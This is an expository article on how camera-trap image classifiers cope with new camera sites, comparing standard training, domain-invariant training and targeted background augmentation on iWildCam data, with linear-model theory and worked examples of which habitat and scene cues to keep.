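# Robustness to Adversarial Domain Shifts and Accuracy on Ordinary Ones: Choosing Which Shifts a Classifier Should Guard Against

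## The camera-trap classifier and the two kinds of change it can meet

A domain shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. An image classifier, a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, usually makes more mistakes after such a shift because some of the regularities it learned in training no longer hold. Its designers can train it not to rely on regularities that might fail. This protects the classifier where those regularities fail but makes it less accurate where they hold, so someone has to decide which shifts to guard against. In wildlife camera pictures, for example, the landscape behind an animal is good evidence of what the animal is, and it would mislead the classifier only if animals appeared in parts of the world where they don't normally live.

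### Camera traps

A camera trap is a camera that ecologists fix in place outdoors, where it takes pictures automatically whenever a sensor detects heat or movement. As Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) describe in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, each trigger produces a burst of one to five frames, about a second apart. Wind and warm air rising from the ground cause false triggers, which produce empty frames. A biologist changes the batteries and memory card once a month. Experts then sort the pictures by species, which takes so long that it limits how much data a study can use.

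The classifier takes over the sorting by labelling each photograph with a species or "empty". In many photographs the animal is hard to see because it is dark, blurred, far away, half behind a bush, camouflaged, or so close that only part of its body shows. The background is usually easier to see, and because the camera never moves, it stays nearly the same from picture to picture. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 cameras for at least six months each and found marked changes over time in both the backgrounds and the species at individual sites. But two pictures from one camera still resemble each other far more than two pictures from different cameras.

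Each camera also photographs some species more often than others. Suppose that one camera, with a forked tree in view, supplied most of the ocelot images in the training data. A classifier can then lower its training error by associating the forked tree with ocelots, which works only at that camera. Background information like this, specific to one camera, is a scene detail. The background also shows whether the camera is in savanna or forest. This is a habitat cue, which helps to predict the species at new sites too. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) sums up nearly a decade of results by saying that models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

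### The iWildCam data and the macro F1 score

A domain is a source of data with its own conditions. Here each domain, or site, is one camera in one place. In-domain accuracy is accuracy on new images from the training sites, and out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on images from sites not used in training.

The standard public test of the difference is iWildCam2020-WILDS, one of ten datasets assembled in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) to reflect shifts that occur in real use. It holds 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries, with 182 possible labels, including "empty", which applies to about a third of the photographs. The training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras. The in-domain test set has 8,154 images from the same cameras, taken on other days, and the out-of-domain test set has 42,791 images from 48 different cameras. Another 32 cameras are used for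 choosing settings. The cameras were assigned to these groups at random, so the test cameras as a group are no more unusual than the training cameras. The number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

The images are also unevenly spread across species, so the benchmark's main score is macro F1 rather than accuracy. For each species, precision is the share of images given that label that actually show the species, and recall is the share of the species' images that receive the label. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over species. For example, an invented test might have 100 images with three species: the great curassow (a large Central American bird), the ocelot and the tapir.

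| Species | Images | Times the model gave this label | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great curassow | 80 | 85 | 78 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Ocelot | 15 | 14 | 12 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tapir | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Accuracy is 91%, since 91 of the 100 labels are right. Macro F1 is (0.95 + 0.83 + 0.33) / 3, or about 0.70, because the model misses four out of five tapirs and the tapir counts as much as the curassow. If the model correctly labeled two of the tapirs it had called curassows, accuracy would rise by two points and macro F1 by about fourteen. Koh and colleagues prefer macro F1 because conservationists often most need to count rare species. However, the average includes only the species in a given test set, so scores from test sets with different species are not strictly comparable.

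With ordinary training, Koh and colleagues obtained a macro F1 of 47.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100) at the training cameras and 31.0 at the new ones. Accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. Macro F1 may have fallen more partly because performance dropped most on rare species, but accuracy also depends on the share of empty frames, which varies between cameras. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) still uses the benchmark, reporting macro F1 to compare ways of adapting CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text.

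### How far accuracy falls at a new camera

The experiment that made the problem widely known is older and smaller, with a cleaner design. Beery and colleagues picked twenty camera locations, with 57,868 images and fifteen animal classes, at random from a collection in the American Southwest. They kept to one region so that the plants and animals would stay much the same and only the scene would change. They used ten locations for training, nine as new locations for testing, and one for validation. At the ten training locations, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days.

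With empty frames excluded, the classifier mislabelled 19.06% of images at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Cropping more than halved the error in both places but left the ratio between them slightly higher. The two test sets had a similar mix of species, so a change in the animals is unlikely to explain the gap. Judging by rather loose trend lines, a species needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error rate at new locations as it did with 500 at familiar ones.

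The result is good evidence that classifiers rely on features specific to a camera. It can't be used to work out how much of the drop is due to the forked tree and how much to the lighting, the viewing angle or the make of the camera, because these all change together. It also isn't much evidence about the effect of habitat, which was roughly constant because the data came from a single region. Other data show drops of similar size. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a study of Parks Canada images in which the best model labelled 95.6% of images correctly at the locations it had trained on, but only 68.7% at new locations.

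Current systems do better, mostly by using a general detector to find the animal and then a classifier to identify it. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested such a system on 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal. On cropped images from cameras excluded from training but belonging to the same collection of projects, the classifier alone reached a macro F1 of 0.991. On images from three unfamiliar projects in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, the full system reached 0.902. SpeciesNet, a global classifier trained on more than 65 million images, named the species correctly in only 53.0% of the images from those three projects, largely because it gave broader labels such as "bovidae family" when its confidence was low.

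A good regional model can thus work well elsewhere, but nobody can be sure of that in advance. Jeon and colleagues ran BioCLIP 2, a large model for recognising organisms, on images from their 546 cameras without further training. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at 162 others. They had cropped the images to the animals but widened each box by half to keep some of the surroundings, so even a modern two-stage system may still classify images that include some habitat.

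### Two ways of training

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. If θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and ℓ for a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse, standard training looks for the θ that minimises

(1/N) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; x_N, y_N)].

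Camera identity appears nowhere in this formula. A forked tree that lowers the loss is as welcome as a spotted coat. What the ecologist wants to be low is a different quantity, the risk, meaning the expected loss on a stated population of data. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, state it for all the sites where the model might have to work:

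R(θ) = Σ P(d) × (expected loss at site d),

where the sum runs over sites d and P(d) is how often each occurs. The training cameras are a limited sample from that population. With few of them, a scene detail can go along with a species by pure accident, and collecting more pictures at the same cameras does not remove the accident.

Domain-invariant training discourages or prevents a classifier from using anything that differs between sites. One method trains a second network to guess which site an image came from, and trains the classifier's internal representation to make that guess fail. Beery and colleagues tried a version of this on their twenty locations and saw no improvement over standard training. Another method pastes each animal onto backgrounds from arbitrary cameras, so that the background no longer indicates which animal is present. Both methods are meant to stop the classifier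 from relying on details like the forked tree. But sites also differ in whether they are savanna or forest, so these methods will tend to remove the habitat cue along with the scene details.

### Ordinary and adversarial shifts

An ordinary shift is a change that is common in deployment. For a camera-trap classifier, it is a new camera in the kind of place where people usually put cameras. In the notation above, the new site is another draw from P(d). The tree, the light and the angle are new, but the link between habitat and species is the same, so an elephant is still more likely in savanna than in rainforest.

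An adversarial domain shift is a real or hypothetical change of environment that someone has chosen to break a cue the model uses. Gao and colleagues give the example of swapping the animals of Kenya and Guatemala. Elephants would then appear in wet forest and ocellated turkeys on dry grassland. The animals would look the same, but the habitat cue would point to species from the wrong continent.

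The term goes back to Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Guarding Against Adversarial Domain Shifts with Counterfactual Regularization*. They divide what an image contains into core features, which belong to the object and stay put, and style features, such as brightness, posture or image quality, which an outside intervention can change. They then score a classifier f by its adversarial loss,

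L_adv(θ) = E[max over Δ of ℓ(Y, f_θ(X(Δ)))],

where Δ is an intervention on the style features, X(Δ) is the image that results and Y is the true label. For every image an imagined opponent picks the most damaging change of style, with no limit on its size, and the losses are then averaged. Attacks that alter individual pixels by imperceptible amounts are a different thing, despite the shared adjective.

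A classifier whose output does not depend on style has the same loss with or without the opponent. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen show that, in a simple linear model and under certain assumptions, standard training produces a classifier with infinite adversarial loss. Adversarial loss does not depend on how likely an intervention is. A cue that holds at 999 sites in 1,000 does no better by this measure than one that holds half the time, provided the opponent is free to reverse it. Whether to count habitat as style is therefore an important decision, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen acknowledge that the line between core and style depends on the circumstances.

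Their own experiments suggest that guarding against a shift can lower accuracy when the shift doesn't occur. In one experiment, models had to tell whether a person in a photograph wears glasses. The researchers lowered the image quality of the training pictures that showed glasses, so that poor quality became a clue. On test pictures with the same pattern, the standard model did better than the guarded model, which could not use the clue. When the researchers reversed the pattern, the standard model did badly, while the guarded model's performance hardly changed.

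### The claim about excessive caution

Gao and colleagues apply this argument to camera traps. The cameras photograph wild animals in their natural habitats, so a shift as drastic as the Kenya-Guatemala swap is unlikely. They write that "being too conservative to this adversarial shift can reduce OOD [out-of-domain] performance" on widespread shifts. On this view, a classifier that ignores habitat to guard against the swap would do worse on images from an ordinary new camera, especially when the animal is too blurred or hidden to identify without habitat cues.

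Whether caution reduces accuracy at ordinary new cameras depends on what it is compared with. Macro F1 at new cameras was 30.2 for standard training, 34.7 when the researchers pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, and 36.5 when they used only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species, which roughly preserves habitat. Pasting onto any background is the cautious option. It scored 4.5 points above standard training and 1.8 points below the version that preserves habitat, so someone who now uses standard training would gain from the cautious option but would gain more from preserving habitat.

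These figures don't show how much the caution would help if the swap happened, because they all come from held-out cameras with the usual animals in front. A classifier that truly ignored the background would score the same before and after the swap, since the animals would look no different. Pasting animals onto random backgrounds may not make a classifier ignore the background completely. How far a habitat-using classifier's score would drop depends on how often the landscape leads it to mislabel a clearly visible animal. Its score at ordinary cameras gives little indication of that, because the landscape there nearly always matches the animal.

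## Deciding which background cues will hold at new sites

To separate habitat cues from scene details, Gao and colleagues ask whether each image feature varies with the site and whether it helps predict the label in the whole population of sites, including those that supplied no training data.

### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues write an image as x = f(x_obj, x_noise, x_d:robust, x_d:spu), where f is an unknown function that turns features into pixels. The d marks features that depend on the domain. "Robust" means predictive at new sites, and "spu" is short for spurious.

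| Feature | Varies with the site? | Predicts the species across all sites? | Camera-trap example |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_obj | No | Yes | The animal's coat and shape (foreground) |
| x_noise | No | No | Whether the animal faces left or right |
| x_d:robust | Yes | Yes | Savanna or forest (habitat cue) |
| x_d:spu | Yes | No | Two trees in view or three (scene detail) |

The formal definition uses statistical independence, written ⊥. Two quantities are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. With y for the species and d for the site, the conditions are

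x_noise ⊥ y and x_d:spu ⊥ y,

x_obj ⊥ d and x_noise ⊥ d,

with dependence in the other four pairings. In plain words, the direction an animal faces and the exact number of trees tell you nothing about its species, while its coat and the habitat do. The coat and the direction tell you nothing about which camera took the picture, while the habitat and the trees do. It follows that P(y | x) = P(y | x_obj, x_d:robust), so the best possible prediction uses the animal and the habitat and nothing else. All this applies to the full population of sites, not to the training cameras alone.

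For camera traps, two of these conditions are idealised. An ocelot's coat appears only at cameras that ocelots visit, so the foreground depends on the site. The classifier actually needs ocelots to look the same at every site. The number of trees isn't strictly independent of species either, because forests have more trees than savannas. But if you already know the habitat, the difference between two trees and three adds no information about the species. So whether "trees" counts as a habitat cue or a scene detail depends on how precisely you describe them.

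### Predictive, constant and causal

A feature can predict the label at new sites without being constant across sites or causing the label. Habitat does this, although it varies between cameras and Gao and colleagues class it as "noncausal". The direction an animal faces is constant, in that every camera records a similar mix, but it doesn't predict the label. Gao and colleagues also study tumour detection in microscope slides from several hospitals. They call the form of the cells the causal feature, yet it varies between hospitals because some treat more patients with advanced cancer.

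That last label is open to dispute, since habitat clearly affects which animals live in a place. Ecologists rely on this when they estimate a species' range from sightings and environmental data, a method that *Species Distribution Modeling for Machine Learning Practitioners* (2021) reviews. If someone clears a forest, different animals will eventually pass the camera, so habitat is one cause of an animal's presence, though not of its identity. An expert would still label an elephant released in a Guatemalan forest as an elephant, so moving animals can break the link between habitat and label.

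Still, habitat influences where animals live, so there is some reason to expect the link to hold at unsampled sites. There is no such reason for the forked tree. Even for habitat, the expectation applies only within a region, because similar grasslands on different continents have different animals.

### A procedure for sorting cues

To decide whether a background cue will hold at new sites, a designer can identify the mechanism that links it to the species, list the changes in deployment that would break that link, judge how often those changes occur, and then test the cue at cameras left out of training. The test isn't enough on its own because the left-out cameras usually belong to the same projects as the training cameras, so a cue that depends on how a project works will pass.

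The choice of species also limits what the check can show. In *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2022) used pictures from sites in Borneo graded into five levels of disturbance, from untouched forest to open ground. They trained classifiers on one level at a time. The mean F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 1) was 0.77 on new pictures from the training cameras. At left-out cameras, it was 0.32 at the same disturbance level and 0.27 at other levels. The tests used somewhat different sets of species, but most of the loss seems to come from changing the camera and little from changing the habitat. However, all 14 classes in the left-out test occurred at all five levels, so habitat could not rule any of them out. A test of how much habitat helps needs species that live in different habitats.

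The number of trees in view fails at the first step because no mechanism connects it with ocelots. Whether the background is savanna or forest is a much better cue, because animals live in particular habitats and the link breaks only when an animal appears outside its usual ones. This cue also remained predictive at held-out cameras in Gao and colleagues' pasting experiment.

The lack of colour in infrared night images is a less obvious example of a cue worth keeping. Night pictures are black and white because the camera uses infrared, and *Comparing fine-grained and coarse-grained object detection for ecology* (2024) suggests that some species may appear only at certain times of day. The lack of colour can therefore help identify the species, and this should hold at a new site because an animal's daily rhythm is much the same there. It would not hold for a project that used a white flash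 to take colour pictures at night, but a designer can find that out in advance. Since night falls everywhere, the cue also varies little between sites, so it belongs with x_obj in the table even though it isn't part of the animal. Domain-invariant training would largely preserve it.

The camera model is weakly linked to species and strongly linked to the project. In *Fox on the Run*, McHenry, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) compared three models at six sites in northern Scotland and found that they differed in how well they detected animals, and that the size of the difference depended on the species. Cheaper cameras missed fast-moving predators, so a picture from a cheap camera is slightly less likely to show a fox. But *Non‐Volant Mammalian Diversity, Occurrence, and Ecological Patterns in a Tropical Montane Forest*, a survey in Sarawak, used one Browning model at 75 of its 81 stations.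 A classifier trained on data from many projects could learn to associate the look of that camera's pictures with the animals of Bornean mountain forest, and would then make errors when a project elsewhere used the same camera.

Projects also replace their cameras. *Real-time island biosecurity surveillance* (Brenner, Rindlaub and colleagues, 2025) describes how a conservation group on Santa Cruz Island, California, switched from cameras with memory cards to networked cameras of another make. Mice made up 28% of the non-empty pictures from the new cameras, up from 4% in an earlier survey, while foxes fell from 60% to 16%. Camera placement, bait and changes in the environment may all have contributed. Whatever the reason, a learned association between the old cameras and foxes would have failed even on the same island, so camera model is best treated as a scene detail.

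A feeding station in view affects which species appear, since food attracts some more than others, but people decide whether to put food there. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) describes a survey across North Carolina that used no bait and pointed its cameras away from bird feeders. White-tailed deer made up 56% of the survey's wildlife images. On Santa Cruz Island, the cameras faced a brick smeared with lure. In a training set that combined the two, a brick would be evidence against deer because of how each project works. The cue is safe to use if the new cameras will follow the same rules about bait. Otherwise, it should count as a scene detail.

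### Animals outside their usual range

Individual species sometimes turn up where a classifier's training data would make them seem very unlikely. This is the realistic form of swapping the animals of Kenya and Guatemala, and there are estimates of how common it is. Chen, Granados and colleagues, in *Combining camera trap surveys and IUCN range maps to improve knowledge*, compared 80 camera-trap surveys with the range maps of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), covering 510 mammal species. Only 4% of the species occurrences were outside the mapped ranges. Jensen, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Mammals on the Margins*, found a higher figure, 16%, for sightings of North American mammals that the public posted on the website iNaturalist.

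Chen and colleagues compared lists of species for each survey area, while Jensen and colleagues counted every sighting, so one thriving population outside the map could count hundreds of times. The 4% is closer to what a camera-trap project would encounter, though it isn't a share of images. Neither figure measures how often habitat is a misleading cue, because an animal just past the edge of its mapped range may be in its usual habitat. But Jensen and colleagues also found 36% of sightings outside maps that cover only the suitable habitat within each range. Animals evidently appear fairly often in places that experts would consider unsuitable for them, which is a reason to let habitat make a species less likely without ruling it out.

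Introduced species are common. Jensen and colleagues identified introductions for 36% of the species they studied, although their method could not always tell an introduced population from a few strays. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Atlas of Living Australia, 2026) uses wild cats and feral pigs, both widespread invaders in Australia, as its example. Introduced species weaken the habitat cue mainly when they arrive after training. If a species is already well represented in the training data, the classifier learns its new habitat along with the old.

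Reintroduced animals usually return to the kind of habitat their species used before. When the US government released grey wolves in Yellowstone National Park in 1995, earlier pictures from the park would have been a poor guide to the new arrivals, and pictures from the wolves' existing range in Canada a better one. A reintroduction affects a classifier less when the training data cover more of the species' range.

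Ranges also move without human help. The river otter, the marsh rabbit and the American mink have expanded within North Carolina, according to North Carolina State University's news site. Jensen and colleagues estimated that 95% of the species they studied had at least one naturally expanding population. They found no general association between expansion and warming, although they had expected more expansion where temperatures had risen most. Expansion was more common where people had less impact and the habitat had changed less. A designer therefore can't rely on a temperature map to predict which cues will fail.

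Moving a model to another continent is the closest of these cases to the full swap, because it can make habitat an unreliable cue for many species at once. *Snapshot Japan 2023* recorded 2,580 detections of wild boar, which is native to Japan and belongs to the same species as Australia's feral pig. A classifier trained only on the Japanese pictures would learn to associate the animal with backgrounds quite unlike much of Australia. But people who move a model to a new continent know they are doing so and can test it there first.

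### When the out-of-range animal is the target

The habitat cue does most harm when the unexpected animal is the one the ecologist is looking for. Santa Cruz Island has native mice but no established rats, and its cameras are there partly to catch the first rat that arrives by boat. If an animal's appearance doesn't depend on the place, the odds that a picture shows a rat and not a mouse are

(odds of rat to mouse in this kind of place) × (probability of this appearance for a rat ÷ probability for a mouse).

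Suppose the training data imply one rat for every 10,000 mice in this landscape, and a blurred picture is 50 times as likely if the animal is a rat as if it is a mouse. The odds of a rat are then 1 to 200, so the classifier labels the picture a mouse. If it ignored the landscape and started from even odds, the odds of a rat would be 50 to 1, and it would label the picture a rat.

If rats really are that rare, a classifier that answers "mouse" will have a higher average accuracy. But mistaking a rat for a mouse can cost far more than the opposite error. Brenner and colleagues report that removing black rats from nearby Anacapa Island cost $1.8 million. If missing this rat led to a similar bill, even a 1 in 201 chance that the animal is a rat would mean an expected cost of about $9,000, far more than paying a biologist to look at the picture.

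The Santa Cruz system avoids the problem by labelling animals only as "rodent", "fox", "skunk", "bird" or "lizard". Biologists then look at every picture labelled "rodent" within 24 hours. In a test, the system found 93.4% of the sequences that contained rodents. Brenner and colleagues can't measure its recall for rats on the island unless rats arrive, but they expect it to do well, based on their experience with mainland pictures.

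A rare record can depend on a single detection. In *Factors Affecting Mammalian Occupancy and Species Richness in Annapurna Conservation Area, Nepal*, 45 cameras detected the northern treeshrew once, and it was the westernmost record of the species. Such a record would be impossible with some systems, such as the one in Jeon and colleagues' main experiments, which assigns zero probability to any species not expected at a given camera.

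### What each method assumes about new sites

One objection to predicting which cues will hold is that nobody can call a cue reliable without knowing where the model will be used. Gao and colleagues define reliability over all possible sites, a population nobody has seen. Even the future of a single camera is uncertain. Jeon and colleagues took a general model that averaged 75.8% accuracy at 20 cameras and trained it further on everything each camera had recorded so far. On pictures from the next period, its accuracy fell to 53.2%. Changes at the site were only part of the reason, since a training method designed for small and uneven sets of examples raised accuracy to 82.2%.

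Every other method also assumes something about new sites. Standard training assumes that they will resemble the average of the training data. Domain-invariant training assumes that whatever was the same at every training site will be the same at new ones. The adversarial loss of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen requires a list of which features can change and which can't. Even a classifier that uses only the animal's appearance relies on each species looking the same everywhere, and it can't use coat colour at night.

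Gao and colleagues assume that new sites come from the same distribution as the training sites. A designer can partly test this by holding some cameras out of training, but the test covers only the kinds of site already in the data. The objection therefore matters little for a team adding fifty cameras to a park where it already works, but much more for a team that publishes a model for anyone to download, because that team can't list the changes its model will be exposed to or judge how often they will occur.

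## Calculating what is lost by ignoring habitat

If new sites do come from the same distribution as the training sites, we can calculate how much is lost by ignoring habitat and compare it with the harm from scene details. Gao and colleagues do this for a linear model, which is far simpler than an image classifier but has exact formulas.

### The linear model

Each site has a list of numerical attributes, μ = (μ_robust, μ_spu). The entries of μ_robust describe its habitat and those of μ_spu its scene details. Every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², so τ² measures how much sites differ from each other. A picture shows these attributes imperfectly, because of fog, darkness or framing:

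x_d:robust = μ_robust + noise, and x_d:spu = μ_spu + noise.

The noise varies from picture to picture with variance σ². The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how easy it is to tell which site a picture came from. When γ² is above 1, pictures from the same site tend to resemble each other more than pictures from different sites, as real camera-trap pictures do. The foreground x_obj and the irrelevant features x_noise have the same distribution at every site.

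The label y is a number, which one can think of as a score for how elephant-like the right answer is:

y = β_obj·x_obj + β_robust·μ_robust + ε.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The coefficients β_obj and β_robust measure how strongly the foreground and the habitat affect the label, and ε is random error with variance σ_ε². Scene attributes don't appear in the formula. The label depends on the true habitat, but the model receives only the noisy picture of it.

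The loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. D is the number of training sites, p_robust is the number of habitat attributes, p_spu is the number of scene attributes, and p_dom is the sum of p_robust and p_spu. Gao and colleagues assume unlimited pictures from each training site, so any remaining error comes from having too few sites.

### Why scene details look predictive

Each site supplies only one combination of habitat and scene, so more pictures from the same cameras can't remove an accidental link between the two. Gao and colleagues call this the finite-domain effect. More pictures do remove accidental links between habitat and anything that changes from picture to picture, such as the direction an animal faces.

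When there are at least as many scene attributes as training sites, some weighted sum of the attributes will almost certainly match the habitat exactly at every training site, just as a straight line can be drawn through any two points. The match is accidental, so at a new site the same sum is unrelated to the habitat.

A model uses such a sum, even though the images also show the habitat directly, because that direct signal is noisy. Hundreds of scene details together identify the camera almost perfectly, and identifying the camera in effect reveals its habitat, which lowers the error at the training sites.

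### The estimator and its risk

With unlimited pictures, every training method considered here finds the right weights for the foreground and gives none to x_noise. The comparison therefore concerns only the features that vary between sites. Let β be the list of their true coefficients, with zeros for the scene details, and θ the weights that a model gives them. At a new site, the model's error is

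(β − θ)·μ + ε − θ·noise.

These three parts are independent, so the risk is the sum of their variances:

R(θ) = σ_ε² + τ²|β − θ|² + σ²|θ|²,

where |v|² is the sum of the squared entries of v. The second term grows when the model gives habitat too little weight, and the third when it relies too much on a noisy view. The best compromise is θ* = w*β, with w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The best model thus gives habitat slightly less than its full weight and gives scene details none. Completing the square gives the excess risk, meaning the risk above that of the best model:

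R(θ) − R(θ*) = (τ² + σ²)|θ − w*β|².

Standard training minimises the same kind of loss, but over the D training sites. Let M be the average of μμᵀ over those sites, a table of how strongly each pair of attributes goes together there. The usual least-squares formula then gives

θ = (σ²I + M)⁻¹Mβ,

where I is the identity matrix. With infinitely many sites, M would equal τ²I and θ would equal θ*. With a limited number, M has eigenvectors, which are directions in the space of attributes, and each has an eigenvalue λ, the mean square of the training sites' positions along it. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, the model keeps a fraction w = λ/(λ + σ²) of the true coefficient. The excess risk is then a sum over directions u:

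Σ (τ² + σ²)(w − w*)²(u·β)².

This is a rearranged form of the eigenvalue formula in the paper's appendix, and the four theorems follow from it.

**Standard training (Theorem 1).** If D is smaller than p_dom, the training sites leave p_dom − D directions uncovered. There λ is zero, so w is zero too and the model ignores whatever part of the habitat signal lies in them. The attributes have no preferred direction, so on average a share 1 − D/p_dom of |β|² lies there. Dropping the other directions, whose contribution can't be negative, gives

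expected excess risk ≥ C|β|²(1 − D/p_dom), where C = τ⁴/(τ² + σ²) = τ²γ²/(1 + γ²).

The last factor has a counterpart in ordinary regression. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) finds a bias proportional to 1 − n/p when the number of examples, n, is smaller than the number of features, p. In Theorem 1, the number of sites replaces the number of examples.

Generic augmentation, such as mirroring a picture, changes x_noise but not the link between background and label. With unlimited pictures, training with it gives the same θ as standard training, so the same lower bound applies.

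**Randomising everything that varies by site (Theorem 4).** Replacing both habitat and scene with random values removes their information about the label, so θ = 0. The excess risk is then exactly C|β|², regardless of the number of sites.

**Randomising scene details only (Theorem 2).** The model now gives scene details no weight, and only the p_robust habitat attributes remain to be learned. Once D is large compared with p_robust, every eigenvalue is probably close to τ² and every w close to w*. To make this precise, Gao and colleagues use bounds that Zhu (2012), in *A short note on the tail bound of Wishart distribution*, proved for the eigenvalues of such random matrices. Eigenvalues far from τ² occur with probability at most 1/D, and even then the excess risk can't exceed C|β|² if γ² is above 1. Adding the two cases gives

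expected excess risk ≤ C|β|² × [1/D + 2(p_robust + 2)log(4Dp_robust) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)].

Here r is any number between 0 and 1 for which D > 2(p_robust + 2)log(4Dp_robust)/(1 − r)², and log is the natural logarithm. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/D and doesn't depend on the number of scene details.

Theorem 3 subtracts this upper bound from the lower bound in Theorem 1 to find numbers of sites at which randomising only the scene details must beat standard training.

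### An example with 200 sites

Gao and colleagues' simulations use τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, so γ² = 10, with 5 habitat attributes and 500 scene attributes. Suppose β has length 1 and there are 200 training sites. Habitat then contributes a variance of 1 to the label, and even the best model leaves 0.091 of it unexplained because the habitat attributes it receives are noisy.

A model that ignores everything site-dependent has an excess risk of C = 10/11 = 0.909. Standard training has an excess risk of at least 0.909 × (1 − 200/505) = 0.549. For the targeted version, log(4 × 200 × 5) is 8.29, so 2(p_robust + 2)log(4Dp_robust) is 116.1. r = 0.23 satisfies the condition because 116.1/0.77² = 195.8, which is below 200. The bound is then 0.909 × [1/200 + 116.1/(200 × 3.3²)] = 0.053.

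| Training method | Average weight on habitat (best: 0.91) | Excess risk at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring everything that varies by site | 0 | 0.909 |
| Standard training, with or without generic augmentation | about 0.37 | at least 0.549 |
| Randomising scene details only | about 0.9 | at most 0.053 |

The bound for standard training is nearly exact here, since the dropped terms add only about 0.001. The bound for the targeted version is very loose. Approximating the spread of the eigenvalues directly gives an excess risk of about 0.0002, so almost all of the 0.053 comes from the method of proof.

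The standard model relies too little on habitat and too much on scene details. At its 200 training sites, its risk (leaving out σ_ε²) averages about 0.04, less than half the 0.091 of the best general model, so someone who tested it only on new pictures from the old cameras would think it excellent. At new sites, its risk is about 0.64.

At these settings, Theorem 3 applies only from 240 to 311 sites, so it does not cover 200. Comparing Theorem 1 with the fuller version of Theorem 2 in the appendix proves that the targeted method has an advantage from 111 to 500 sites. In the simulations with 100,000 examples, the gap was also large outside the range of Theorem 3.

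How far these figures apply to real cameras depends mainly on the ratio of sites to site-dependent scene attributes, and nobody knows how many independent attributes a photograph contains. With 20 scene attributes instead of 500, 200 sites would be plenty and standard training would do well. The loss from ignoring habitat depends on how much habitat affects the label and how clearly pictures show it, not on the number of scene attributes. With τ² still at 1, this loss falls from 0.909 to 0.5 if σ² rises from 0.1 to 1.

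### Unlimited pictures and few pictures

The example suggests that ignoring all site-dependent cues is worse than standard training, and with unlimited pictures this is true for any set of training sites. In each direction, the excess risk grows with the distance between w and w*. A model that ignores these cues has w = 0, so its distance is w*. Standard training has w between 0 and 1, so if its w is too large, it exceeds w* by less than 1 − w*. When τ² is at least σ², w* is at least one half, so 1 − w* is no larger than w*. Standard training therefore can't do worse in any direction.

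The argument fails if σ² is larger than τ², that is, if pictures show the site poorly. The best weight is then below one half, and a model trained on a few sites can give the background so much weight that ignoring it would have been better.

It can also fail when pictures are scarce. Gao and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 examples in total, or 25 per site when there are 200 sites. They added 500 irrelevant features and used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They chose the strength of the penalty using held-out examples from the training sites, measured error at 1,000 new sites, and repeated everything with ten random seeds.

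Ignoring everything site-dependent gave a lower error than standard training or generic augmentation when there were few sites, but a higher error when there were more. Randomising only the scene details did much better than generic augmentation at every number of sites below 1,000. Generic augmentation had made no difference with 100,000 examples, but it helped here because it stopped models from memorising individual examples by their irrelevant features.

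The formulas suggest why avoiding site-dependent features helps when there are few sites. With 20 sites, standard training can gain at most 0.909 × 20/505, or 0.036, from using these features, and the error from estimating hundreds of extra weights from 5,000 examples can easily be larger. With 200 sites, the possible gain is 0.36.

On real photographs, pasting animals onto arbitrary backgrounds beat standard training. This result contradicts the ranking for unlimited pictures but not the one for small samples. Small samples may not be the reason, though, because pasting may leave some habitat information in place and an image classifier isn't linear.

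### If the model isn't linear

In the linear model, habitat adds the same amount to the label whether the animal is sharp or blurred, but for a real classifier, the savanna is almost redundant when the elephant in front of it is clear. The constant loss in Theorem 4 therefore doesn't apply to real classifiers, and ignoring habitat would reduce accuracy only a little for a camera that takes mostly clear pictures.

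Linearity also affects what standard training learns. In the linear model, scene details get weight only through accidental links with habitat, so with enough sites their weight falls to zero. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, can learn background features that have no link to the label. During training, many units each become active almost only for examples of one class. Background features in those examples shift the unit's weights in one direction, and examples of the other class don't offset the shift because the unit is inactive for them. In a linear network the shifts from the two classes cancel, and the paper proves that such a network learns almost nothing about the background.

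So the formula for θ fails for such networks, and so does the conclusion that more sites will remove the weight on scene details. Whether this causes errors at ordinary new sites is less clear. The network in the proof makes few errors on new data with the same kind of backgrounds. It fails when the background features change from positive values to negative ones, which were absent from its training data.

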